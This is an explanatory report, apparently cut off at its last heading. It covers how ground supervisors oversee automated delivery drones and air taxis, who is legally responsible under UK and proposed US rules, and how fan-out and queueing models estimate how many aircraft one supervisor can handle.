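# Supervising uncrewed aircraft from the ground: the supervisor's role, how many aircraft one person can oversee, licensing and liability

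## What a ground supervisor does during a flight

An uncrewed aircraft flies with no pilot aboard. Small ones already deliver packages and fast food, and companies are testing larger ones as air taxis for short passenger trips. Software flies both kinds while a person on the ground watches and can step in. That person is called the supervisor here, whatever their company or legal title. "Operator" here means the company that runs the flights, not the supervisor. "Remote pilot" is a legal term for a person who flies an aircraft from outside it or can intervene in its flight. Most of these flights go beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), so the supervisor cannot see the aircraft directly and depends on screens.

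This section uses Wing and Wisk as examples. Wing, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, already runs a delivery service. Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, is developing a four-passenger electric air taxi that takes off and lands vertically, but it has not yet started service. Ryan reported in *Second Wisk Gen 6 Aircraft Begins Flight Testing* that a second test aircraft had joined one that first flew in December 2025, and that Wisk had yet to test the change from hovering to wing-borne flight. In November 2026 Wisk opened a test landing site in Hollister, California, to try landings without GPS, according to AIN's *Wisk Opens Vertiport for Autonomous eVTOL Testing* (2026).

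### From steering to supervising

In the familiar form of remote control, a person steers the aircraft with a joystick, watching it directly or through its camera and correcting its path from second to second. This takes both hands and all of the person's attention, so each person steers one aircraft.

Software keeps an automated aircraft stable and on its route, while the supervisor checks its progress and can change the plan. A supervisor with only one flight to follow can keep its whole situation in mind.

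A person supervising many aircraft cannot watch each one continuously. The supervisor switches between flights, using alerts to decide which to check next, and at times nobody is looking at a given aircraft. The number of aircraft in flight under one supervisor is the supervision ratio, written 1:N, so 1:3 means three aircraft to one person. UK regulators use the term multiple simultaneous operations (MSO) when one remote pilot is responsible for several independently flying aircraft. In an m:N operation, a team of m people shares responsibility for N aircraft. How manageable these arrangements are depends on exceptions, the events that the automation does not settle alone and that need a supervisor's attention or decision. A high ratio is comfortable if exceptions are rare and come one at a time, but two at once can make even a low ratio difficult.

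### A planned air-taxi flight

The fullest account of a Wisk flight is *Concept of Operations for Uncrewed Urban Air Mobility* (2023), which Boeing wrote with Wisk and other affiliates. It follows a flight through twenty steps and describes a service for 2028 to 2032. Typical trips cover 30 to 60 nautical miles at 110 to 120 knots, between 1,200 and 4,000 feet above the ground.

A fleet manager in the company's operations centre first turns forecasts of passenger demand into a detailed plan for each flight, covering the aircraft, the route, the landing slots, the battery reserve and the alternative landing sites. The fleet manager files the flight plan with air traffic control and books space with the manager of the vertiport, a landing site for air taxis. Shortly before departure, the fleet manager updates the plan with the latest weather and passes it to the supervisor, whom Wisk calls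 a multi-vehicle supervisor.

The supervisor reviews the plan and accepts or rejects it. A supervisor who accepts it becomes responsible for the operation and safety of the flight, has the final say on changes, and then uploads the plan to the aircraft. Meanwhile the ground crew charge the batteries, help passengers board, and check weight and balance. They also decide whether the aircraft is fit to fly, since the supervisor is not there to inspect it. Boeing assumes that the aircraft cannot taxi under its own power, so the crew tow it to the take-off pad.

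The supervisor asks air traffic control for clearance to fly the entire route, then sends the aircraft a signal authorising take-off. The aircraft takes off by itself within its time window. In the air it controls its own balance, follows the route and keeps checking that it has enough energy to reach an alternative landing site. The supervisor monitors the aircraft's position, battery reserve and condition, watches the weather and winds, and handles the radio. Air traffic controllers remain responsible for keeping the aircraft apart from other traffic and can order a change of speed or path. Boeing expects such orders to be rare, because the routes would avoid other published routes. A hospitality employee in the operations centre talks to the passengers.

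Before the aircraft lands, the supervisor, the vertiport manager and air traffic control confirm that its slot is still free. If they cannot, the supervisor decides whether the aircraft should wait, arrive later or go elsewhere. If the pad is clear, the supervisor runs a final system check, and the aircraft lands and switches off its motors. The supervisor then files a report and disconnects from the aircraft, which ends their responsibility for it.

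A routine flight therefore requires at least three decisions from the supervisor: accepting the plan, authorising take-off and confirming the landing. Boeing puts flights at half an hour or less. If three aircraft flew half-hour trips back to back, one supervisor would make eighteen of these decisions an hour, or about one every three minutes, plus any needed to handle exceptions. Charging time between flights would lower that rate, but even the lower rate fits poorly with what Jonathan Lovegren, Wisk's chief of autonomy and airspace integration, told Aviation Week. He said supervisors will likely "not be doing much at all" when nothing is wrong, though he listed take-off approval, weather tracking and some talk with air traffic control among their tasks.

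### A working delivery service

Wing's Hummingbird drone weighs about 15 pounds, takes off vertically and then flies on a fixed wing. A fleet manager does not plan its flights in advance. Wing says that choosing the drone, planning the route and coordinating with other drones are all automated from the moment a customer places an order. AVweb's *FAA Reviews Wing Drone Delivery Expansion In Houston* describes the flight profile in a draft assessment by the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The drone flies at 150 to 300 feet and 51 knots, descends to a hover 23 feet above the delivery point, lowers the package on a line and returns to its base, which Wing calls a nest.

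Wing calls its supervisors pilots in command. In *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery*, a company post from December 2022, Blanks described them overseeing flights that might be in Virginia or Texas from offices in Palo Alto and the Dallas-Fort Worth area. They have no joystick and no live video from the drones. They monitor the progress of deliveries, the weather, other air traffic and the state of the whole system, and they respond to alerts. When a drone needs to be physically handled, for instance to reposition it on its charging pad, a ground employee does it.

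*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024), a joint study by Oregon State University and Wing, describes what a ground supervisor has on screen. The left monitor showed Wing's delivery interface, with the active drones and a weather report. The right monitor showed a message channel and a map of crewed aircraft, based on the position signals they broadcast (a system known as ADS-B). When a crewed aircraft came near, the supervisor had to notice it, look up its details, judge its path relative to the drones and take action if needed. When high winds or low cloud arrived, the supervisor was expected to pause the system, which stopped further drones from taking off.

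The pause button shows how much the two jobs differ. Wisk's supervisor has to accept a plan, obtain a clearance and confirm a landing for each aircraft, so every extra aircraft adds work. Wing's supervisor watches an area, where a storm or a passing helicopter is a single problem however many drones are flying. Adams and colleagues say that reliable automation changes the task from managing each drone to monitoring the drones and the airspace around them. Wisk plans to start with one supervisor for three aircraft, a ratio it has tested in simulation with NASA according to Ryan (2026), in *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*. The FAA (2024) described Wing's design as allowing up to twenty aircraft per pilot. The difference in duties helps explain this gap, and the other obvious reason is that Wisk's aircraft are designed to carry passengers.

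### What an intervention is

Supervisors in both services intervene without taking the controls. Wisk's *Creating a New Role in Aviation* rules out any "stick and rudder pedals" for the supervisor, who can instead, for example, send the aircraft to another landing site, redirect it when air traffic control asks, or order an immediate precautionary landing. In each case, the supervisor chooses the outcome and the aircraft works out and flies the manoeuvre.

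In Boeing's concept, if the destination closes during a flight and there is time, the fleet manager prepares a revised plan and coordinates it with air traffic control. The supervisor approves and uploads the plan, and the aircraft flies the new route. If a controller wants an immediate turn, the supervisor can enter a heading or an altitude directly, much as an airline pilot sets an autopilot. This is the closest Wisk's supervisor comes to steering, and Boeing suggests that it may then be wise to reduce the number of aircraft that person oversees. Boeing also foresees two controllers giving one supervisor spoken instructions about different aircraft at once. It suggests remedies, such as one-button acknowledgement, but says that human-factors studies and operational testing must first prove them safe.

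Wisk keeps people away from the controls partly because of human limits. Lovegren argued that people are poor at moving suddenly from a relaxed state to intense activity, and that waiting for a supervisor to react in an emergency would add risk. Wisk therefore designs the aircraft to start landing by itself after a critical failure. Lovegren's argument draws on two ideas from human-factors research. Workload is the share of a person's mental and physical capacity that a task takes up. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A supervisor with a low workload may have lost track of a flight by the time it suddenly needs a decision.

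Boeing's concept gives the supervisor more to do in an emergency than Lovegren's account suggests. The aircraft starts the emergency procedure, but the supervisor can override it, and a colleague may take over the other aircraft so that the supervisor can concentrate on the one in trouble. The two accounts are consistent if the supervisor makes only decisions that can wait a minute or two, such as which landing site to use, and is never needed for a split-second rescue. Even then, the override is useful only if the supervisor knows enough about that flight to use it well.

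### The command link and other traffic

Everything the supervisor sees and orders passes through the command link, a radio or data connection that carries commands to the aircraft and status reports back. Wisk's *How Autonomous Flight Works* describes encrypted radio and satellite channels. Wing's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) from the FAA, which does not cover paid delivery beyond visual line of sight, requires the control station to display altitude, position, direction, ground speed, distance from the station, battery condition, and the strength of the command and navigation signals. The station must also alert the pilot if performance degrades, a drone leaves its permitted area, something intrudes, or the link fails.

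"Lost link" is the name for a failure of that connection, and it removes the supervisor's power to intervene at the moment it happens. The aircraft has to have its instructions already. Boeing's sequence for an air taxi runs as follows:

1. The aircraft tries to regain the connection.
2. If that fails, it transmits the code 7400, which tells air traffic control that the link is down.
3. The supervisor contacts air traffic control by another route and checks that controllers can see the code.
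4. The aircraft continues along the route that controllers last cleared and lands by itself.

Flights last up to half an hour, so if communication drops, passengers could spend most of a trip in an aircraft that nobody on the ground can redirect. On its page, Wisk promises automatic "safe landing procedures" in that case, but doesn't specify whether the aircraft would continue to its destination or land sooner.

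For a small drone with nobody aboard, coming down early is easier. If the drone loses its link, Wing's 2025 waiver requires it to immediately follow a set route to regain the link and, if that fails, to carry out the procedure in Wing's application. According to Wing's *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver*, a drone that cannot complete its mission either returns to the nest or makes a slow, controlled landing, aiming for trees or fields where people are less likely to be. Staff then go out to collect it.

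The aircraft must also stay clear of others without a pilot looking out of the window. The equipment and procedures for this are called detect and avoid. Boeing allows for sensors on the aircraft, on the ground or both. When a collision threatens, the aircraft manoeuvres to avoid it without needing the supervisor's approval, and the supervisor may afterwards order it back on course. Wing uses ADS-B to assess the airspace before a flight and detect-and-avoid technology during it, according to AVweb's *Drone Delivery Service Wing Gets More Flight Freedom*, and the FAA has let it fly without human observers along the route. Its supervisors still watch the map of crewed traffic, so they are a second check on the automation.

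### Why companies want one person to oversee several aircraft

The companies give cost and scale as their reasons. Boeing's concept assumes that remote supervision will make flights affordable by removing the weight and cost of flight crews. Wisk says only autonomy can deliver the safety, scale and low prices the industry needs. Lovegren expects each supervisor to start with three aircraft and move to five, eight, or ten or more as technology, procedures and rules develop.

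With one supervisor for every three aircraft (1:3), each flight bears a third of a supervisor's pay. At 1:10 it bears a tenth, so most of the possible saving per flight is already made at 1:3. The higher ratios matter more for recruitment, because 300 aircraft in the air need 100 supervisors on shift at 1:3 and 30 at 1:10. The pressure to raise the ratio is even greater for deliveries. Wing's Houston proposal, on which the FAA completed an assessment in August 2026, allows for up to 75 nests with a maximum of 400 deliveries a day from each, or up to 30,000 flights a day in one metropolitan area, each carrying a small package.

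However, the supervisor's pay is only part of the labour cost. An air taxi would still need fleet managers, hospitality staff and a ground crew to tow, charge and inspect it, and some of that work replaces what a pilot aboard would do. The saving also depends on meeting Boeing's own condition that supervising several aircraft must prove at least as safe as existing piloted flight.

### Two meanings of "autonomous"

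Wisk calls its aircraft autonomous, and the short version of Boeing's *Concept of Operations for Uncrewed Urban Air Mobility* (2023) describes such aircraft as "autonomous rather than remotely piloted". The companies mean that the aircraft flies itself and nobody steers it from the ground. Under UK and EU drone law, as of December 2026, a flight is autonomous only if no remote pilot can intervene. A Wisk supervisor can divert the aircraft or order it to land, so a normal Wisk flight would not be autonomous in that sense.

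Boeing's terminology is also inconsistent. The full concept defines "human-over-the-loop" as automation that leaves no possibility of human intervention, but the short version uses the phrase for a supervisory station with final authority over the flight. Boeing writes that the supervisor "will not function as a remote pilot" because automation does the piloting. However, the legal term "remote pilot" includes anyone who can intervene, even if they never touch the controls.

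## Deciding who is legally responsible for the flight

Aviation law gives the main duties for a flight to one person, the pilot-in-command, and lawmakers wrote those duties for someone sitting in the aircraft. The pilot-in-command decides whether the aircraft is fit to leave and is responsible for how it flies. The pilot-in-command may also break the ordinary rules when safety requires it, as the Law Gazette noted in covering a UK consultation. If nobody aboard can do these things, lawmakers have to make someone else responsible. They can treat the supervisor on the ground as a pilot, move most of the duties to the operator, or create a new legal role with its own duties.

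The Law Commission of England and Wales, an independent public body that recommends changes to the law, has compared these options. The Department for Transport and the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK's aviation regulator, asked it to review the law on uncrewed flight. *Aviation Autonomy*, its final report of 20 May 2026, recommends treating the supervisor as a pilot. The recommendations do not change the law by themselves, and the government has until May 2027 to respond in full. In the United States, the FAA's proposed Part 108, a set of rules for drones flying beyond visual line of sight, would instead put most of the responsibility on the operator.

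### Who counts as a remote pilot

UK and EU drone law use the same definitions because the UK kept the EU's drone regulations when it left the EU. A remote pilot is the person responsible for conducting the flight safely. They may work the controls or, while the aircraft flies automatically, monitor its course, as long as they can intervene and change it at any time. The narrow legal meaning of "autonomous" comes from article 2(17) of Regulation 2019/947, which the Law Commission (2024) cited in its consultation.

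A person who has the power to intervene in a flight is its remote pilot, even if they never send a command. The Law Commission acknowledges that this definition makes it hard for a flight to count as autonomous rather than remotely piloted. Its first recommendation is still to keep the definition, because it makes clear who is accountable and covers a wide range of automation. Most of those it consulted agreed, for both drones and air taxis.

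### Treating the supervisor as a pilot

Once the supervisor is a remote pilot, the law has to settle which of a pilot's duties come with the title. UK law calls the pilot-in-command of a commercial air transport flight, such as a passenger service, the commander. The Law Commission recommends giving the remote pilot of such a flight the commander's responsibilities. For an air taxi, the remote pilot would have to ensure before departure that:

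- the aircraft is airworthy;
- the required instruments and equipment are installed and working;
- weight and balance are within limits;
- baggage and cargo are properly loaded and secured;
- the aircraft will stay within its operating limits throughout the flight.

The remote pilot would also be responsible for the safety briefing and seat belts, and would have to refuse anyone drunk enough to endanger the flight. In 2024 the provisional plan was to give that last duty to the operator, according to Canadian Lawyer's *UK Law Commission targets flying taxis in latest legal reform proposal*. The remote pilot could authorise passengers to restrain a violent fellow passenger, since there may be no crew aboard to do it. The remote pilot would also report events such as damaging bird strikes and manoeuvres ordered by the collision-avoidance system.

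The Law Commission's scheme would give the supervisor much more responsibility than Boeing's concept gives Wisk's supervisor, since Boeing's concept leaves the aircraft's fitness to the ground crew and the passengers to a hospitality employee. Those people could still do this work under the Law Commission's scheme, but the supervisor would be legally responsible for it. In the UK, the supervisor of three air taxis would be the remote pilot of all three and, if the government accepts the recommendations, also their commander.

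The Law Commission also recommends clarifying the wording of existing laws. Many UK aviation rules refer only to a "pilot" or "pilot-in-command", so a remote pilot might escape a duty by arguing that the word means somebody on board. The Commission would make both terms include remote pilots in the Air Navigation Order 2016 and the relevant rules on flight operations and airspace. It would also clarify in the same laws that "operator" covers the company running an uncrewed flight. Otherwise, greater automation could make the company's duties less clear just as the company takes on more of them.

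No specific UK law forbids one person from piloting several drones at once, except in the "open" category of low-risk flights that need no prior approval. No law clearly permits it either. The Law Commission recommends that, if the CAA and the government decide to allow it, the regulations should state that one remote pilot can serve several aircraft at once. The CAA would decide the number case by case. Clearer law might encourage more trials, which regulators need before they can write detailed safety requirements.

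### The argument over a separate role

Some of the people the Law Commission consulted expect a "flight supervisor" to emerge in the longer term, someone who oversees several aircraft and overrides the automation only when necessary. Its answer was that a person who can override the automation is already a remote pilot. It gave four reasons for not creating a separate role now:

1. It would be difficult at present to tell a flight supervisor from a remote pilot.
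2. The term "remote pilot" fits existing drone law and the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation.
3. The remote pilot's role is sufficient, so a new one is unnecessary.
4. The industry is too young for anyone to define the new role for every kind of operation.

The argument from inexperience is persuasive for air taxis, since Wisk has yet to carry a paying passenger, but it is weaker for delivery drones. Wing has run a supervised service for years, and the FAA has drafted a role for drones that carry no people. Lawmakers could do the same and leave air taxis until later. The claim that the existing role is sufficient assumes that duties written for one cockpit suit a person supervising ten aircraft, which is the main point in dispute. A better reason not to create a separate role is that the two jobs are hard to tell apart. If both people can divert or land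 an aircraft, a company could choose the title with the lighter duties.

The Law Commission also uses "flight supervisor" for a different job that might exist in the long term, when flights are autonomous in the legal sense. This person could not intervene in the flight, but could still be legally responsible for pre-flight checks, for some matters during the flight such as briefings and seat belts, and for reporting accidents. These duties could instead go to cabin and ground crew, or to the operator, who could delegate the practical work to a flight supervisor or others. The Law Commission leans towards the operator, but made no formal recommendation because too much about such flights is unknown.

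### Moving the duties to the operator

Part 108 is still a proposal, and the final rule may change anything described here. Congress ordered the rule in the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024. The FAA missed its first deadline, in September 2024, and published the proposal on 7 August 2025. The official record, FAA (2025), lists 1,025,014 comments. The FAA took further comments until 11 February 2026, but only on right of way and on devices that make aircraft electronically visible to one another, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*. It did not reopen comments on the people who supervise flights. The White House office that reviews regulations received the final rule on 10 July 2026 and was still reviewing it as the legal deadline of 7 December approached, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

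The FAA argues that the pilot's role in drone flights has shrunk and will keep shrinking. In a passage of its proposal reproduced in DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025), the agency writes that the industry has come to rely on technology instead of human intervention, partly because a drone has no responsible person aboard to ensure safety. The proposed rules would therefore make the operator responsible for safety and compliance, including training its staff, keeping records and making sure that people are fit for duty. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), a law firm's summary, calls this a "corporate responsibility model". The rules would not cover flights with people aboard, so they would not apply to Wisk's air taxi.

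The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two positions that operators with a certificate, the approval for higher-risk operations, would have to fill. Despite the title, the "operations supervisor" is a manager, responsible for safety and security across the company. This person would have to ensure that flights meet the regulations and the aircraft's operating limits, and that all staff have the training and knowledge they need. The "flight coordinator", whom this reference calls the supervisor, would directly oversee the aircraft from a screen and intervene if necessary to keep conditions safe. Neither would need an FAA pilot certificate. The operator would have to record the names of the staff assigned to each flight, so investigators could find out who was overseeing it.

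A flight coordinator could intervene only in limited ways. The drones would be highly automated and have simple controls, and the coordinator would give high-level commands instead of steering, as DLA Piper (2025) explained in a review of the comments. Industry groups and many operators objected that this shuts out the traditional pilot and removes a human backstop. Services like Wing's already operate without that backstop, since their supervisors cannot steer the drones.

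A more serious complaint is that the proposal makes it unclear who is accountable. The drone company DroneUp opposes removing the remote pilot, and calls "flight coordinator" an ambiguous term that falls short of aviation's established safety roles. Drone companies have an interest in cheaper staffing, so DroneUp's opposition deserves some weight. Under the existing US rules for small drones, the remote pilot in command is directly responsible for the flight and has final authority over it. AirData, a drone-software firm, describes the operations supervisor as the final authority in the new scheme. If that reading is right, a manager who may not be watching any of the flights would have final authority over safety, while the person watching would have to intervene but would bear much less of the legal responsibility.

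The proposal therefore borrows from two models, putting the main responsibility on the company and creating a new role for the person who oversees the flights. Someone doing that job, with the power to send a drone down, would be a flight coordinator without a pilot certificate in Texas but a remote pilot in England.

### International and European rules

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards under the Chicago Convention. Its rules of the air make the pilot-in-command responsible whether or not that person is handling the controls. An airline captain remains responsible while the autopilot flies, and the same reasoning extends easily to a ground supervisor who can intervene.

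In July 2024 ICAO published its first high-level standards for operating remotely piloted aircraft, as Part IV of Annex 6 to the Convention. They apply from 26 November 2026 and, according to the Law Commission's summary, cover detect and avoid, communications, emergency procedures, the certification and training of operators, and the command link. The standards are built around a remote pilot, which explains why the Law Commission did not want the UK to drop the term. But they are for international flights, so a country that wanted a role other than remote pilot for drones delivering food within one city would have more freedom than the Law Commission's appeal to the Convention suggests.

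In the "specific" category of EU and UK drone law, the regulator approves each operation after a risk assessment. If a flight is autonomous, the operator must allocate the duties that a remote pilot would otherwise hold, such as keeping to the approved limits and avoiding collisions. The Law Commission doubts that this can work, since no individual is in a position to carry out those duties during the flight. It recommends that UK law should instead require the operator to use an aircraft that can carry them out by itself.

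### One supervisor, ten aircraft and two commands

An extreme case shows the difference between the models most clearly. Suppose a supervisor has ten delivery drones in flight and only two commands, "pause all" and "land". The supervisor cannot steer the drones, choose a new route or set an altitude. "Land" brings down one drone of the supervisor's choice at a place that its software selects. "Pause all" might only stop further take-offs, as Wing's pause button does, or make every drone in the air stop and hover.

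The table applies the UK definition and the proposed US duties to each command, supposing that it is the only one the supervisor has.

| The supervisor can | Position in UK law | Position under the proposed Part 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Land any one drone | Remote pilot of all ten | A flight coordinator able to intervene in each flight |
| Make all ten hover | Probably remote pilot of all ten | Able to intervene, but only in every flight at once |
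| Stop further take-offs | Not the remote pilot of drones already in the air, whose flights are autonomous | Unable to intervene in flights under way, so unable to do the coordinator's job |

The Law Commission's dividing line is clear, but it depends on a design choice that the company makes. In the UK, deleting the "land" button could move responsibility for the flights from the supervisor to the company, even though the drones would fly exactly as before. The company would still need the CAA to approve autonomous flights, and the CAA might well refuse.

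A supervisor who keeps the button has a remote pilot's duties but little of a remote pilot's control. If a helicopter approaches one of the drones, the supervisor can order the drone to land but cannot turn it away, and it may still be in the helicopter's path as it descends. If a drone strays into restricted airspace, landing may leave it inside. A hover command can make matters worse, because it delays the other nine flights and drains their batteries. In nearly every case, safety depends on what the aircraft does by itself. For autonomous flights, the Law Commission's remedy is to require the operator to use an aircraft that can avoid collisions and stay out of restricted areas. That duty would suit this operation at least as well, but the law would class these flights as remotely piloted.

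### Whether one person can command ten flights

A supervisor of ten air taxis would also take on the commander's duties for each of them. If the aircraft flew half-hour trips back to back, there would be twenty departures an hour, or one every three minutes. Checking the five pre-flight matters listed earlier for each departure would mean a hundred checks an hour, not counting briefings and seat belts, which is more than anyone could do in person.

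Airline captains already rely on others for some pre-flight work, such as loading baggage. The Law Commission accepts that remote pilots will rely on ground staff even more than other pilots do, and expects aircraft to report more about their own condition as technology develops. It suggests guidance on how remote pilots can satisfy themselves that others have done the checks, how far they may delegate, and what should happen if they have doubts. A supervisor might be able to be responsible for the pre-flight duties for many aircraft, given reliable information and a real right to refuse a departure.

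Decisions during the flight are harder to delegate because there may be no crew aboard. If a passenger becomes violent in one aircraft while another needs a new landing site, the person who is legally the commander of both has to delay one decision or pass it to a colleague.

The Law Commission replies that making one person legally responsible promotes clarity and therefore safety. This is a strong argument, because when the ground crew, a fleet manager and a supervisor share responsibility for a check, each can assume that another has done it. A single duty-holder has to ask whether it was done, and has the authority to stop the flight if the answer is unsatisfactory. But the Law Commission makes the same argument for autonomous flights, where it would like the operator to be solely responsible for safety. The argument therefore supports having one duty-holder but does not show that it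 should be the supervisor.

Legal responsibility for a flight should depend on who controls the risk. The supervisor is best placed to refuse a particular departure or order a particular landing. The operator decides how many aircraft each supervisor has, what the screen shows, which commands exist and how many colleagues are free to help. A supervisor can fairly be the commander of ten flights if they can act on each one separately, refuse any of them, and hand one over when two need attention. If the only commands available are "pause all" and "land", the supervisor doesn't meet these conditions, and the operator should hold most of the duties. UK law could come close to this result without creating a new role, because the Law Commission would also require air-taxi operators to hold a certificate, run a safety management system and have enough resources for the scale of their operations.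 Compensation is a separate matter, since aviation law already makes carriers or aircraft owners pay for many kinds of damage without proof of fault.

### Handing over responsibility during a flight

A flight might also change category partway through. For example, an air taxi could cruise with nobody able to intervene, then come under a supervisor's control for the landing. The UK's drone regulation does not cover such changes, and the Law Commission found very little discussion of them among companies or regulators. It did not recommend allowing them, because too little is known about the human factors. If the government decides to allow them, the Law Commission wants the regulations to set out the conditions for a transfer and state who is legally responsible before, during and after it.

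Responsibility is most difficult to assign during the transfer itself. When an aircraft has a problem and calls for a supervisor, it seems better for the operator to remain responsible until the supervisor accepts the transfer. If responsibility passed at the moment of the call, the supervisor would be responsible for a flight they had not yet looked at. Supervisors need time to build up situation awareness, and two aircraft may call at once. Keeping the operator responsible during the wait would also give it a reason to keep enough supervisors free.

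A commander has to ensure that the aircraft is airworthy and properly loaded before it leaves, but a supervisor who joins mid-flight had no chance to refuse the departure. These pre-flight duties would have to stay with the operator, or with whoever accepted the aircraft on the ground. Boeing's concept avoids this problem by making the supervisor responsible from accepting the flight plan until disconnecting after landing.

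A failed command link can also leave nobody able to intervene in a flight, even when no transfer was planned. A literal reading of the UK definition might then change the flight from remotely piloted to autonomous and release the supervisor from responsibility in the middle of an emergency. That would be a poor result, because the supervisor still has to deal with air traffic control. A sensible rule would treat the flight as remotely piloted throughout and judge the supervisor only on what they could still do.

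## Calculating how many aircraft one person can oversee

A company can estimate its supervision ratio before anyone starts supervising. It needs to know how often each aircraft raises an exception and how long the supervisor takes to deal with one. In this section's example, each aircraft raises one exception an hour, and each exception takes two minutes. These figures are made up, but they are simple enough to show how the methods work and how much their answers can differ.

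### Fan-out

Roboticists call the number of robots that one person can run at once the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a formula for it in 2003. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its user stops paying attention to it. Interaction time is how long the user then spends on it before it can be left alone again. One robot therefore takes up this share of the user's time:

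interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time)

If one robot takes a fifth of a person's time, that person can run five. Turning the fraction over gives the formula:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

A robot that someone steers continuously has almost no neglect time, so its fan-out is about one. In the example, each aircraft flies unattended for 58 minutes of every hour and needs the supervisor's attention for the other two. Dividing 58 by 2 and adding 1 gives a fan-out of 30 aircraft.

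If each of thirty aircraft has two minutes of exceptions an hour, the supervisor has sixty minutes of work every hour. The supervisor could keep up only if each exception started just as the last one ended, for a whole shift without a break. Thirty is therefore the upper limit, and companies should plan for fewer.

The formula also has no term for what an aircraft loses while it waits for help. Olsen and Goodrich explained the formula with a robot that crosses a field of trees and rocks and stops when it meets an obstacle. A stopped robot wastes time, but a waiting aircraft also keeps using its battery. Olsen and Goodrich also warned that interaction takes longer as the number of robots grows, because the user has to remember what each one was doing.

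Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the idea in 2004 on people who directed simulated robots through mazes. They first measured neglect time by giving a robot a random goal and timing how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. The results were much longer than the robots' neglect times in actual use. People stepped in when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and they set shorter goals than the robots could manage because they did not trust them. The measurement also ignored the time people spent attending to robots that were already moving. Olsen and Wood replaced neglect time with the time a robot actually works between commands, which fitted their results better. The simulated robots could not crash, so users would probably trust real machines less.

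*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) builds this problem into a new model that separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long its user thinks it can. It finds that the two most common fan-out models overestimate fan-out. The robot's ability sets only an upper limit, and actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the gap between the robot's ability and the user's estimate widens. If the supervisor in the example felt uneasy and checked every aircraft for two minutes every twenty minutes, the maximum number they could oversee would fall from 30 to 10, even though the aircraft were just as reliable.

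Interaction time is also easy to underestimate. Olsen and Wood divide it into four parts: scanning all the robots and choosing one, recalling that robot's situation, working out what to do, and entering the command. In their experience, entering the command was a minor part, so a company that timed only the clicks would get a ratio that is far too high. When Olsen and Wood cut the display's resolution so that users had to scroll around the maze, their measure of interaction effort rose by 25% to 46%. In the example, a 25% rise would make each exception last two and a half minutes and lower the ceiling to 24 aircraft.

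### Exceptions as a queue

Exceptions do not take turns. Two may come within a minute of each other and the next not for half an hour, so some aircraft have to wait even when the supervisor has plenty of free time overall. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, estimates how long. Its simplest standard model, known as M/M/1, has one server, here the supervisor, and depends on these assumptions:

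- exceptions arrive at random and independently of one another, at a steady average rate;
- the time needed to deal with one also varies at random, with many short cases and a few long ones (an exponential distribution);
- one supervisor deals with one exception at a time;
- the queue can grow to any length.

The waits below also assume that the supervisor takes exceptions in order of arrival. If λ is the number of exceptions arriving per minute and μ is the number the supervisor can clear per minute, then:

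share of time busy = λ ÷ μ

average wait = λ ÷ (μ × (μ − λ))

Ten aircraft produce ten exceptions an hour, so λ is 1/6 per minute. The supervisor can clear one every two minutes, so μ is 1/2 per minute. The supervisor is busy a third of the time, and an exception waits one minute on average before the supervisor starts on it.

| Aircraft | Share of time busy | Average wait | Chance that another exception arrives during a two-minute one | Chance of waiting over five minutes |
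|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 0.2 minutes | 6% | 1% |
| 10 | 33% | 1 minute | 26% | 6% |
| 20 | 67% | 4 minutes | 47% | 29% |
| 30 | 100% | Grows without limit | 62% | Approaches 100% |

The fourth column includes only exceptions from the other aircraft and is based on the current exception lasting exactly two minutes. Even at 1:10, about a quarter of exceptions will still be in progress when another begins.

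Doubling the fleet from ten aircraft to twenty makes the average wait four times as long, and with twenty-five aircraft the average wait is ten minutes. A supervisor who is busy a third of the time soon clears a backlog, but one who is busy five-sixths of the time has little time to clear one, so each new exception is likely to wait behind earlier ones.

The model overestimates waits because it assumes that an aircraft already waiting for help keeps raising new exceptions at the usual rate. If a waiting aircraft raises no more until it has had help, the average wait at twenty aircraft falls to about two and a half minutes. At thirty, the queue no longer grows without limit, but the average wait is still about seven minutes.

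The estimate is too optimistic if the two minutes per exception leave out the time a supervisor needs to work out what is happening on an unfamiliar flight. If that adds one minute, so that each exception lasts three, the average wait at ten aircraft rises from one minute to three, and the supervisor never catches up once there are twenty aircraft. Planners can easily miss an extra minute, so a company should run the calculation with a range of times before relying on any one answer.

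### How long an exception can wait

Whether a four-minute wait is acceptable depends on how soon the exception would cause harm. An air taxi at 120 knots covers two nautical miles a minute. At the average waits in the table, it would fly less than half a mile before the supervisor attended to it at 1:3, two miles at 1:10 and eight miles at 1:20. On a trip of 30 to 60 miles, eight miles may be acceptable if the question is which landing site to use and the battery has ample reserve.

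Traffic conflicts leave much less time. A delivery drone flying at 51 knots and a helicopter approaching head-on at 100 knots close a gap of two nautical miles in about 48 seconds. An average wait of one minute for the supervisor is already too long, so no reasonable supervision ratio makes it safe to queue that conflict. The aircraft has to avoid the helicopter by itself, as Boeing's concept requires, and the queueing calculation is useful only for exceptions that can wait.

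For exceptions that become dangerous if left waiting, the long waits matter more than the average. Suppose an exception becomes dangerous after five minutes. With three aircraft, about one exception in a hundred waits longer than that, or one late response every 32 hours. With ten aircraft, there is one roughly every hour and a half, and with twenty, almost six an hour. Going from three aircraft to twenty increases the fleet less than sevenfold but makes late responses more than 180 times as frequent. A company that wanted about 99% of exceptions to get attention within five minutes would have to limit each supervisor to three aircraft, a tenth of the fan-out figure.

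A sensible supervisor would deal with the most urgent exceptions first. This shortens the wait for urgent cases and lengthens it for the others. But the supervisor has to look at each new alert to judge its urgency, which takes time away from the exception in hand, and the method fails when two urgent cases arrive together.

### NASA's model of air-taxi radio calls

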